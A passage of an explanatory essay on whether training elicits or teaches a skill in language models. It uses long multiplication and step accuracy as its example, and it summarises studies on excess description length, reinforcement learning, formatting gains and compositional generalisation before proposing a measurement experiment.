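Another test is to train a model on short products and measure its accuracy on longer ones. If accuracy on four-digit products rises from 72% to 97%, then under the constant-rate model, step accuracy has risen from 99% to 99.9%. Accuracy on 20-digit products should then rise from 0.03% to 45%, even without training at that length.

An increase of about that size would suggest that training improved steps the model uses at every length. If only the four-digit score improved, the model might have learned something specific to short products, such as a fixed layout with four rows. But misplaced rows or a step error rate that rises with length could also keep a real improvement in the arithmetic from showing up in the scores for longer products.

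Transfer shows how general a skill is, but even perfect transfer doesn't show that the skill was there before training, because teaching can also produce a general skill. The 321-parameter network had no earlier skill to elicit, yet what it learned in training carried over to far longer numbers.

### Excess description length

Donoway and colleagues propose measuring how much useful information a model absorbs during training. They base the measure on prequential coding, a way of sending a list of answers using a model that learns from each one.

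Alice has a set of problems and answers, while Bob has only the problems. Both start with the same model and follow the same training procedure. Alice encodes the first answer using the model's predictions, and Bob decodes it. They both train their copies on that answer, so their models stay identical, and Alice moves on to the next one. An answer to which the model gives probability q takes −log₂ q bits, so less probable answers take more bits.

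The total number of bits that Alice sends is the prequential description length. Some of this cost would remain even for the trained model, so Donoway and colleagues subtract it. The result is the excess description length, or EDL:

EDL = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) − n × L_test

Here ℓᵢ is the model's loss on answer i just before it trains on that answer, n is the number of training examples, and L_test is the final model's average loss on new answers. Training may go through the examples several times, but the sum includes only losses from the first pass.

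Suppose a model gives four correct training answers probabilities of 1/8, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/2. Encoding these answers takes 3, 2, 1 and 1 bits, or 7 in total. If encoding each new answer with the final model takes 1 bit, EDL is 7 − 4 × 1 = 3 bits. The model has absorbed 3 bits of information that also help it with new problems.

### Simple cases

Donoway and colleagues use five toy models to show how EDL behaves. In one, the training answers are random. The model may memorize them, but this doesn't help it predict new answers, so the expected EDL is zero. A researcher can check a real measurement in the same way by shuffling the answers.

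In another case, one example shows the model which of several rules to apply. If a symbol could stand for any of 64 operations, all equally likely and all giving different answers, one worked answer takes 6 bits to encode and identifies the operation. Donoway and colleagues use this case to explain how a single example can elicit a skill. Under their conditions, the example adds as many bits to EDL as it removes from the uncertainty about the rule, although they say it can add fewer. The conditions require that exactly one rule fits the observed answer and that every possible answer is produced by the same number of rules, so there must be as many answers as rules.

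A model can also learn a rule that rarely matters. If the rule saves 5 bits on 1% of problems, it saves only 0.05 bits per problem on average, so EDL can be low even when the model improves a lot on a few inputs. Another toy model separates format from skill. A language model may quickly learn to begin with "The answer is", which can look like progress on the task, so Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the answer itself.

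The remaining toy model describes a task made up of many separate facts, each of which a language model must see at least once. The table compares it with the symbol example. Both imaginary language models start at 6 bits per answer. One knows all 100 digit products but not that the symbol means multiplication. The other knows what the symbol means but has to learn each digit product separately.

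| Training examples | EDL per example, only the symbol unknown | EDL per example, 100 products unknown |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 bits | 0.03 bits |
| 10 | 0.6 bits | 0.28 bits |
| 50 | 0.12 bits | 1.1 bits |
| 179 | 0.03 bits | 1.8 bits |
| 1,000 | 0.006 bits | 0.6 bits |

When only the symbol is unknown, the first example supplies all the missing information, and average EDL falls from then on. When the products are unknown, each example at first helps with only a small share of new problems. Average EDL peaks at about 179 examples, by which point the model has seen about 83 of the 100 products. Total EDL levels off at 6 bits when the symbol is unknown and 600 bits when the products are unknown, although both models started with the same loss.

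### The proposed signatures and their evidence

Donoway and colleagues identify elicitation and teaching by three signs:

| Sign | Elicitation | Teaching |
|---|---|---|
| EDL per example as the training set grows | Falls throughout | May rise before it falls |
| Total EDL compared with the improvement | Small | Large |
| EDL per trainable parameter above which adapters do worse than full fine-tuning | About 0.01 to 0.1 bits | More than about 1 bit |

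The evidence comes from a companion paper, *Bits That Count*, which covers arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions, instruction following and multi-step reasoning. A single example sometimes brought out a large part of a model's best performance. The models included Llama 3 versions with 1 to 8 billion parameters, Qwen2.5 versions with 1.5 to 14 billion, and a one-billion-parameter TinyStories model.

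In the most convincing experiment, Donoway and colleagues taught models a skill in advance, such as multiplication written with an operator. They report that this turned a later teaching task into an elicitation task and cut the information thresholds by a factor of about 10 to 100. Because they knew which models already had the skill, they could test whether EDL detects it. When they shuffled the training answers, EDL fell almost to zero, as the theory predicts.

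The threshold for adapters is less reliable as a general rule. The adapters in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* learned random identification numbers, which were certainly new to them, yet they stored well under 1 bit per parameter. That figure isn't directly comparable to the threshold, because it measures stored facts, while the threshold marks the point where performance suffers. Still, teaching can clearly produce an adapter with only a fraction of a bit per parameter.

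EDL also depends on the training procedure. A model trained with a learning rate ten times lower may reach the same final accuracy more slowly, so its early answers take more bits to encode and EDL is higher. The theory also doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning. Donoway and colleagues list both limits.

The same gain in reliability at long multiplication could look like elicitation or teaching, depending on how quickly the model learned. If the model gives the correct text of each step a probability equal to its step accuracy, encoding the written-out steps of a 20-digit product takes 11.6 bits at 99% accuracy and 1.2 bits at 99.9%. If training on one product were enough to raise accuracy from 99% to 99.9%, EDL would be about 10 bits. If the number of bits per product instead fell steadily over 100 products, EDL would be about 520 bits.

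When a model is missing a fact, total EDL and EDL per example can give conflicting signs. If the model lacks only one of the 100 digit products, total EDL is just 6 bits, as in the symbol example, but EDL per example rises until about the 179th example. The rise shows that the model is being taught, but it would be very hard to measure because EDL per example peaks at only 0.018 bits.

### Three views of a gain in reliability

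No test so far settles whether raising step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% counts as eliciting a skill or teaching one. One view is that reliability is part of the skill, so raising it is teaching. Before training, the model gets about 0.03% of products of 20-digit numbers right, and it would be odd to say that it can multiply them. After training, it gets 45% right. This view fits well with Harding and Sharadin's account of capability, in which reliable success is part of the evidence that a model has a capability.

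The best objection to saying that training taught the model to multiply is that the untrained model might do even better by taking a majority vote of three attempts at each step. If its errors are independent, it would get 79% of 20-digit products right this way. The vote adds no arithmetic and doesn't change the model's parameters, so if the untrained model does outperform the trained one, it's hard to see what training taught. Even if the model and the vote together count as a larger system with a new capability, the correct digits still come from the untrained model.

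Others would say that the gain is elicitation because the operation was already present. A model that gets 99 of 100 steps right must have some way of doing them. This seems to fit Donoway and colleagues' category of eliciting a "demonstrated" capability, where the model shows the skill before training and then improves at using it.

The elicitation view is persuasive for mistakes that the model usually avoids on another try, but wrong for those it repeats. A model that always gets 7 × 8 wrong also has 99% accuracy on digit products, but training that corrects this mistake supplies a missing fact, which is teaching under the definitions used here, however small the gain. Asking the model for the same step many times would show which kind of mistake training had removed.

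The distinction between eliciting a skill and teaching it may be only one of degree. The numbers of examples, trained parameters, attempts and bits can all increase gradually, and none has a natural point where elicitation ends. A training run can also do both, for example by making most steps more consistent while correcting one wrong digit product.

The best objection to this view is evidence that some skills appear suddenly. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) cites earlier work in which models of the same size either solved a task reliably or failed completely, depending on their random starting values. It studied Pythia language models with 14 to 410 million parameters, using ten training runs for each size, and found that abilities emerged sharply when a network learned the attention patterns a task required. If a model either has such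 a pattern or lacks it, eliciting a skill differs in kind from teaching one.

The objection has some force, because task length can make a gradual change look sudden but wouldn't explain why the jumps coincided with new attention patterns. However, the objection concerns how small networks first acquire a skill. A model with 99% step accuracy probably already has the necessary patterns, and its improvement to 99.9% could still be gradual.

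## What training experiments show about gains in step reliability

Training can raise a model's multiplication accuracy from near zero to 100% without making any step more reliable. In other cases, it supplies something the model lacked or makes it err less often on steps it could already do. The final score can be the same in all three cases.

### Learning when to write the working

In *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025) trained small GPT-2-style networks from scratch on 808,000 products of two numbers, with four, five or seven digits each. They chose what share of the examples showed the full schoolbook working, and the rest gave only the question and the answer.

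When 10% or 25% of the training examples included intermediate steps, the networks got almost no products right with greedy decoding, however long they trained. Tsilivis and colleagues then switched to GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that samples several answers to each question and favors those that score better than the others. Accuracy quickly rose to 100%, and the responses became longer.

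The networks had already learned to multiply, but only when they wrote out the steps. In some runs, accuracy was about 10% or 25% when sampling from the network's probabilities, matching the share of training examples that showed the steps. The network wrote out the steps about that often and was then almost always right, but it guessed the answer the rest of the time.

Greedy decoding hid this ability. A response begins either with working or with a marker that introduces the answer, and greedy decoding picks the more likely one. It therefore picks the marker when the probability of starting with working is below about half.

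Guessing a ten-digit product almost never earns a reward, so nearly all rewarded responses contain intermediate steps, and the network starts to write them more often. Once it does so more than about half the time, greedy decoding produces intermediate steps too.

Tsilivis and colleagues analyze this mathematically on a simpler task, deciding whether a string of bits contains an odd or even number of ones. Guesses are right half the time there, so the reward favors working less strongly. Suppose a share p of the responses contain correct working and the others are guesses. Among the right answers, the share with working is then

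p / (p + (1 − p)/2) = 2p/(1 + p)

If each round of training uses only the correct answers from the previous round, the share of answers reached by working through the steps grows from 10% to 18%, 31% and then 47%. On this task, greedy decoding switches from guessing to working when that share reaches one third, so three rounds are enough to make it switch. In multiplication, guesses almost never succeed, so a single round would bring the share close to 100%.

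The method needs a starting network that already gives some correct answers. When the numbers had seven digits and 10% of the examples showed the working, the networks failed to learn from the worked examples in all three runs, and reinforcement learning also failed. On the bit task, starting reinforcement learning too early sometimes made the responses longer without making them correct.

By the pass@k test, reinforcement learning in the successful runs elicited an ability the network already had. A network that is right in 10% of samples has a 99.9% chance of getting at least one correct product in 64 attempts. Its step accuracy was already close to 100% when it wrote out its working, so reinforcement learning had almost no step errors to remove and instead changed how often the network used the method. The network had learned the method earlier, from training on the worked examples.

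### A missing intermediate quantity

A small network did not learn long multiplication from answers alone. Bai and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer on 80,800 products of four-digit numbers, with the digits reversed so that the network wrote the units first. It got 81% of digits right but only about 1% of whole products, even after 60 passes through the data.

The network quickly learned the units, tens and leading digits, and later the hundreds digit. It never learned the four digits in between. Each of these depends on a column total, which is the sum of all the digit products that belong in the column, plus the carry from the column before. (Bai and colleagues call this a running sum, but it isn't the same as the running sum of rows in written multiplication.)

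In 1234 × 5678, the tens column gets 4 × 7 + 3 × 8 = 52. The carry of 3 from the units makes 55, so the digit is 5 and the carry is 5. In the thousands column, four products of single digits add up to 60, and a carry of 6 makes 66.

Bai and colleagues trained linear probes to read these totals from each network's internal activity. The probes were far less accurate on the failed network than on one that had learned to multiply. The researchers had trained the successful network on examples with full working, removing eight tokens of the working after each pass through the data until only the questions and answers remained.

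They then added a second training signal, which trained two of the network's attention heads to predict the column total at each digit of the answer. With this signal, a two-layer network got 99% of products right, still without writing out any intermediate steps.

The added training signal taught the network to form the column totals it needed for multiplication, rather than making an existing skill more reliable. A perfect learner could have worked out these totals from the answers, but the network trained on answers alone did not. The signal's success is better evidence that the totals were missing than the probe results are, since a network may contain a quantity in a form that a linear probe can't read.

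The result may not carry over to larger models. Bai and colleagues cite earlier work in which a fine-tuned two-billion-parameter model leveled off at 95%. That score suggests the model learned most of what the small networks missed, although the researchers count it as a failure. The experiment also used answer-only multiplication, so there are no written steps whose reliability could be compared.

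### Accuracy that stops at the trained sizes

Dziri and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3, a model now long out of date, until it was almost perfect on multiplication problems of the sizes it had trained on, but not on larger ones. Their dataset of about 1.8 million problems with answers but no working included nearly every problem up to three digits by three and four digits by two. They held back 10% of these for validation and 10% for testing.

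The near-perfect score on the test products is weaker evidence than it seems, because every test problem closely resembled many problems in the training data. For a test problem such as 345 × 678, the training data would have included 345 multiplied by roughly 720 of the 900 three-digit numbers.

They used their longest runs to look for grokking, in which a network begins to generalize long after it has fit its training data. They trained for the equivalent of 60 passes through the answer-only data, at a cost of $50,000, and 40 passes through examples with full working, at a cost of $40,000. Performance on larger products did not improve in either case.

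GPT-3 therefore did not generalize to longer operands. Its digit products and carries could still have improved, because longer numbers also need more rows and wider shifts, and the failure could come from those steps, which the model was never trained on.

Training on short problems can sometimes produce a skill that extends to much longer ones. In *To Infinity and Beyond*, Malach, Saremi and colleagues (2025) trained Mamba, a type of network with a fixed amount of internal memory, on additions of up to five digits. The training examples showed it how to read and write digits in an external memory with explicit commands. The trained model could add numbers of up to 1,000 digits, and the researchers report similar results for multiplication.

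The commands probably help because the model fetches its digits one after another, so a longer number requires more repetitions of the same steps rather than a new layout. The examples spelled out the whole procedure, so the model was also being taught, but it was taught a general skill.

### Fewer execution errors after reinforcement learning

Experiments on pretrained models show in more detail which errors reinforcement learning removes, although the evidence comes mostly from school mathematics. In *Decomposing Elements of Problem Solving*, Qin, Park and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train three Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on MATH, a set of high-school problems. They divided problem solving into planning (choosing the right steps), execution (carrying them out correctly) and verification (catching errors), and measured the first two.

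GPT-4.1 mini graded 64 solutions to each of 500 test problems. It first checked whether a solution contained every essential step of the reference solution and, if so, looked for mathematical or logical errors that led to a wrong answer. Even the smallest model planned most problems correctly, but execution was much weaker, especially in the smaller models. Reinforcement learning improved execution at all three sizes and had less effect on planning.

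After training, the models made fewer elementary mathematical mistakes and basic logical errors, but roughly as many mistakes about high-school material as before. Qin and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning made the models more stable without teaching them new mathematics.

Of these studies, this one comes closest to measuring step reliability before and after training. However, its execution grade applies to a whole solution, which has three or four steps on average. For example, if the grade for a four-step solution rose from 60% to 80%, step accuracy would have risen from about 88% to 95%. Each step is also much larger than a digit product or a carry.

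The gain counts as elicitation under the pass@k test. Training didn't significantly increase the number of test problems that the 1.5-billion-parameter model could solve at least once in 64 attempts. The largest gains, about 35 percentage points, came on problems it had solved in about 60% of attempts before training.

Training also made accuracy depend much less on temperature. Before training, raising the temperature caused more failures on easy problems. Afterward, the model did about equally well at every temperature from 0 to 1.2.

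Lowering the sampling temperature can greatly improve a model's accuracy on a long calculation without any training. Halving it from 1 to 0.5 squares the odds between any two tokens. Suppose that at a temperature of 1, a model gives the right digit a probability of 99% and a single wrong digit 1%. Halving the temperature raises the odds of the right digit from 99:1 to 9,801:1. Over the 800 steps of a 20-digit product, the chance of success rises from 0.03% to 92%.

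Like voting, a lower temperature helps only with steps where the right digit is already the most likely one. If a training run gave the same improvement, it would be eliciting an ability the model already had.

Reinforcement learning may not help every kind of step equally, since it seemed to reduce copying errors more than arithmetic errors in the probability problems described earlier. This is a reason to measure copying, carry and partial-product mistakes separately.

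### Gains that come from formatting

A model may also score higher because the grading program can now find its answers. Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, gave answers to math problems a strict score, which required the right answer in the trained format, and a lenient score, which ignored the format. A short run of reinforcement learning raised the strict score of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct from 5% to 17.5%, while the lenient score changed much less. The share of answers in the required format rose from 9% to 53%.

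Du and colleagues then compared the model's internal activity before and after training, using a sparse autoencoder, which breaks the activity into features that people can interpret. The features that became stronger responded mostly to arithmetic operators, the edges of formulas and the breaks between steps. Adding these features to the untrained model's activity raised its strict score to 19.2%, about the same as the trained model's. This reproduced the gain without training, which is good evidence of elicitation.

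Longer training improved the format and also raised the lenient score, from 30.0% to 40.8% after 2,000 further steps. Du and colleagues treat the higher score as a modest improvement in reasoning, which came more slowly than the change in format.

They also studied 29 GSM8K problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, using greedy decoding, got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterward. Before reinforcement learning, the model solved these problems in 23.5% of attempts on average, and it solved each one at least once in 64 attempts.

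This result needs a comparison group, because a model might solve most GSM8K problems within 64 attempts, including those it still got wrong after training. Some of the 29 may also have changed by chance, since a small change to a network can flip a greedy answer. Still, the average of 23.5% is far too high to come from lucky guesses.

### Correct steps that the model cannot combine

Reliability on single steps is sometimes not enough to make a model reliable on sequences of them. Qu (2026) showed this in *Primitives and Paths* with two operations on a five-digit string. One moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds 3 to the first digit and drops any carry. Applied in that order, they turn 27415 into 74152 and then 04152. Qu trained three small models on each operation separately, then tested them on sequences of two to four operations that included both.

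The language models were almost perfect on every operation when tested on one at a time. Under the constant-rate model, they should have been almost perfect on the short sequences too. Instead, each language model failed in all 9,600 attempts (64 on each of 150 problems), so its failures on the whole task were not occasional slips.

Qu then gave other copies of the models 100 or 300 examples of combined operations and applied the same reinforcement learning to all of them. The table shows success rates before and after the reinforcement learning.

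| Model | Combined examples | One attempt | At least one of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0 | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 100 | 6% → 45% | 18% → 48% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 300 | 75% → 99% | 89% → 100% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0 | 0% → 48% | 0% → 50% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 100 | 55% → 98% | 63% → 99% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 300 | 96% → 99% | 99% → 100% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0 | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 100 | 5% → 31% | 7% → 32% |
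| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 300 | 19% → 87% | 53% → 97% |

Without combined examples, both Qwen models stayed at zero after reinforcement learning. Gemma improved because it occasionally succeeded during training. Before reinforcement learning, it could solve 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts, which was enough for the reward to have an effect. A model can therefore score zero on a test set and still have a rare ability that training can build on.

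The tests of elicitation give conflicting results for the combined examples. The long run of failures suggests that the examples taught the models how to go from one operation to the next. But there were only 100 examples, and such a small number usually suggests elicitation.

With 100 combined examples, reinforcement learning then raised the share of problems that Qwen3 could solve within 64 attempts from 18% to 48%. The model therefore solved new problems, as well as succeeding more often on those it could already solve. Its success rate on one attempt was almost as high, at 45%, so it solved most problems either nearly every time or not at all. Voting would not help much with the unsolved ones.

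Testing a step alone can also underestimate a model. Qu trained some models on the first operation and 300 combined examples, but never on the second operation by itself. These models almost always failed when asked for only the second operation, yet they used it correctly in some complete solutions.

Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, found a similar limit in modular arithmetic. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on calculations modulo 11, replacing the numbers with arbitrary symbols so that the model couldn't rely on ordinary arithmetic. Reinforcement learning helped the model solve chains of three to five linked problems only if the fine-tuning had included chains of two.

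Both papers cite an earlier study in which reinforcement learning did teach models to combine skills they had learned separately. The difference in results may depend on whether a model finds a few correct solutions by chance, as Gemma did.

### Practice on longer calculations

Krishnamurthy and colleagues also varied the number of steps, which makes their main experiment more relevant to long multiplication. One version of the model learned to find an unknown starting number by working backward from the result. After fine-tuning on problems with two to five steps, it solved nearly 100% of new problems of the same lengths. The table shows how it did on problems with six to nine steps.

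| Training | Accuracy on six to nine steps |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on two to five steps | 38.9% |
| Then reinforcement learning on two to five steps | 25.6% |
| Or reinforcement learning on six to nine steps | 96.0% |

After fine-tuning, the model solved only 38.9% of the longer problems, which a constant error rate per step can't explain. If it solved 98% of the shorter problems, its step accuracy was about 99.4%, and it should have solved about 96% of the longer ones. It reached that level only after reinforcement learning on longer problems. This training seems to have extended the model's reliability on short calculations to longer ones. Because the model could already solve some of the longer problems, the training appears to have elicited an ability it already had.

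The model could clearly do short problems, but it needed practice at the new length before it could apply the same skill there. This is a problem for anyone who wants to use transfer as a test.

Another version had learned to work both forward and backward, but chose between the two methods at random. Reinforcement learning on longer problems raised its accuracy from 47.0% to 95.7%. Most of this gain came from choosing the method that suited the problem, and less came from using each method more accurately. The networks in the multiplication experiment similarly learned to write out their working.

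### The missing before-and-after measurement

None of these studies measures step error rates in written multiplication before and after training. Final scores can't replace this measurement, partly because the same training can produce very different results. In the experiment by Wu and colleagues, Qwen got 92% of products right after fine-tuning on correct working, while Llama got 2%, and these scores don't show which steps caused the difference.

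The experiment would need a pretrained model that still makes mistakes on products of up to 20 digits, which rules out the strongest current models. The model would write every digit product, carry, row and running sum in a fixed layout so that a program could check each one. Training could use products of up to ten digits and reward only the final answer. The test would use the same set of unseen problems before and after training, covering four to 20 digits.

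The checker would record the first mistake in each calculation and work out a step error rate for each kind of mistake. Measuring an error rate of 1 in 1,000 to within about 20% takes roughly 100 mistakes. At that rate, about 180 products of 20-digit numbers would be enough to measure the overall error rate. Measuring separate rates for copying, carry and partial-product mistakes would take about 100 mistakes of each kind.

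A method that Qu calls the handoff curve would show where in the calculation the gain occurs. The experimenter gives the model the first t steps of a correct solution and measures H(t), the chance that it completes the rest correctly. If the model never repairs its mistakes, then

chance of getting the first t steps right = H(0) / H(t)

If a model completes 13% of 200-step products by itself and 37% when given the first 100 steps, then by itself it gets all of those first 100 steps right about 37% of the time, which implies an average accuracy of about 99% per step. Plotting the completion rate against the number of steps supplied, before and after training, would show whether reliability rose evenly or only at a few hard steps.

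The experimenter should also have the untrained model repeat the steps it got wrong, with the correct inputs, to separate occasional slips from mistakes it usually makes. Three controls would help interpret the gain: the untrained model at a lower temperature, the untrained model with a majority vote on each step, and a copy trained only on the layout.

| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The untrained model does as well with a lower temperature or voting | Training made existing skills more consistent |
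| Training corrects steps that the untrained model usually gets wrong | Training supplied something the model lacked, unless more context also corrects them |
| Training on the layout alone gives the same gain | The model already had the arithmetic and needed the format |
| Error rates fall only on products of up to ten digits | The gain depends on practice at those lengths |
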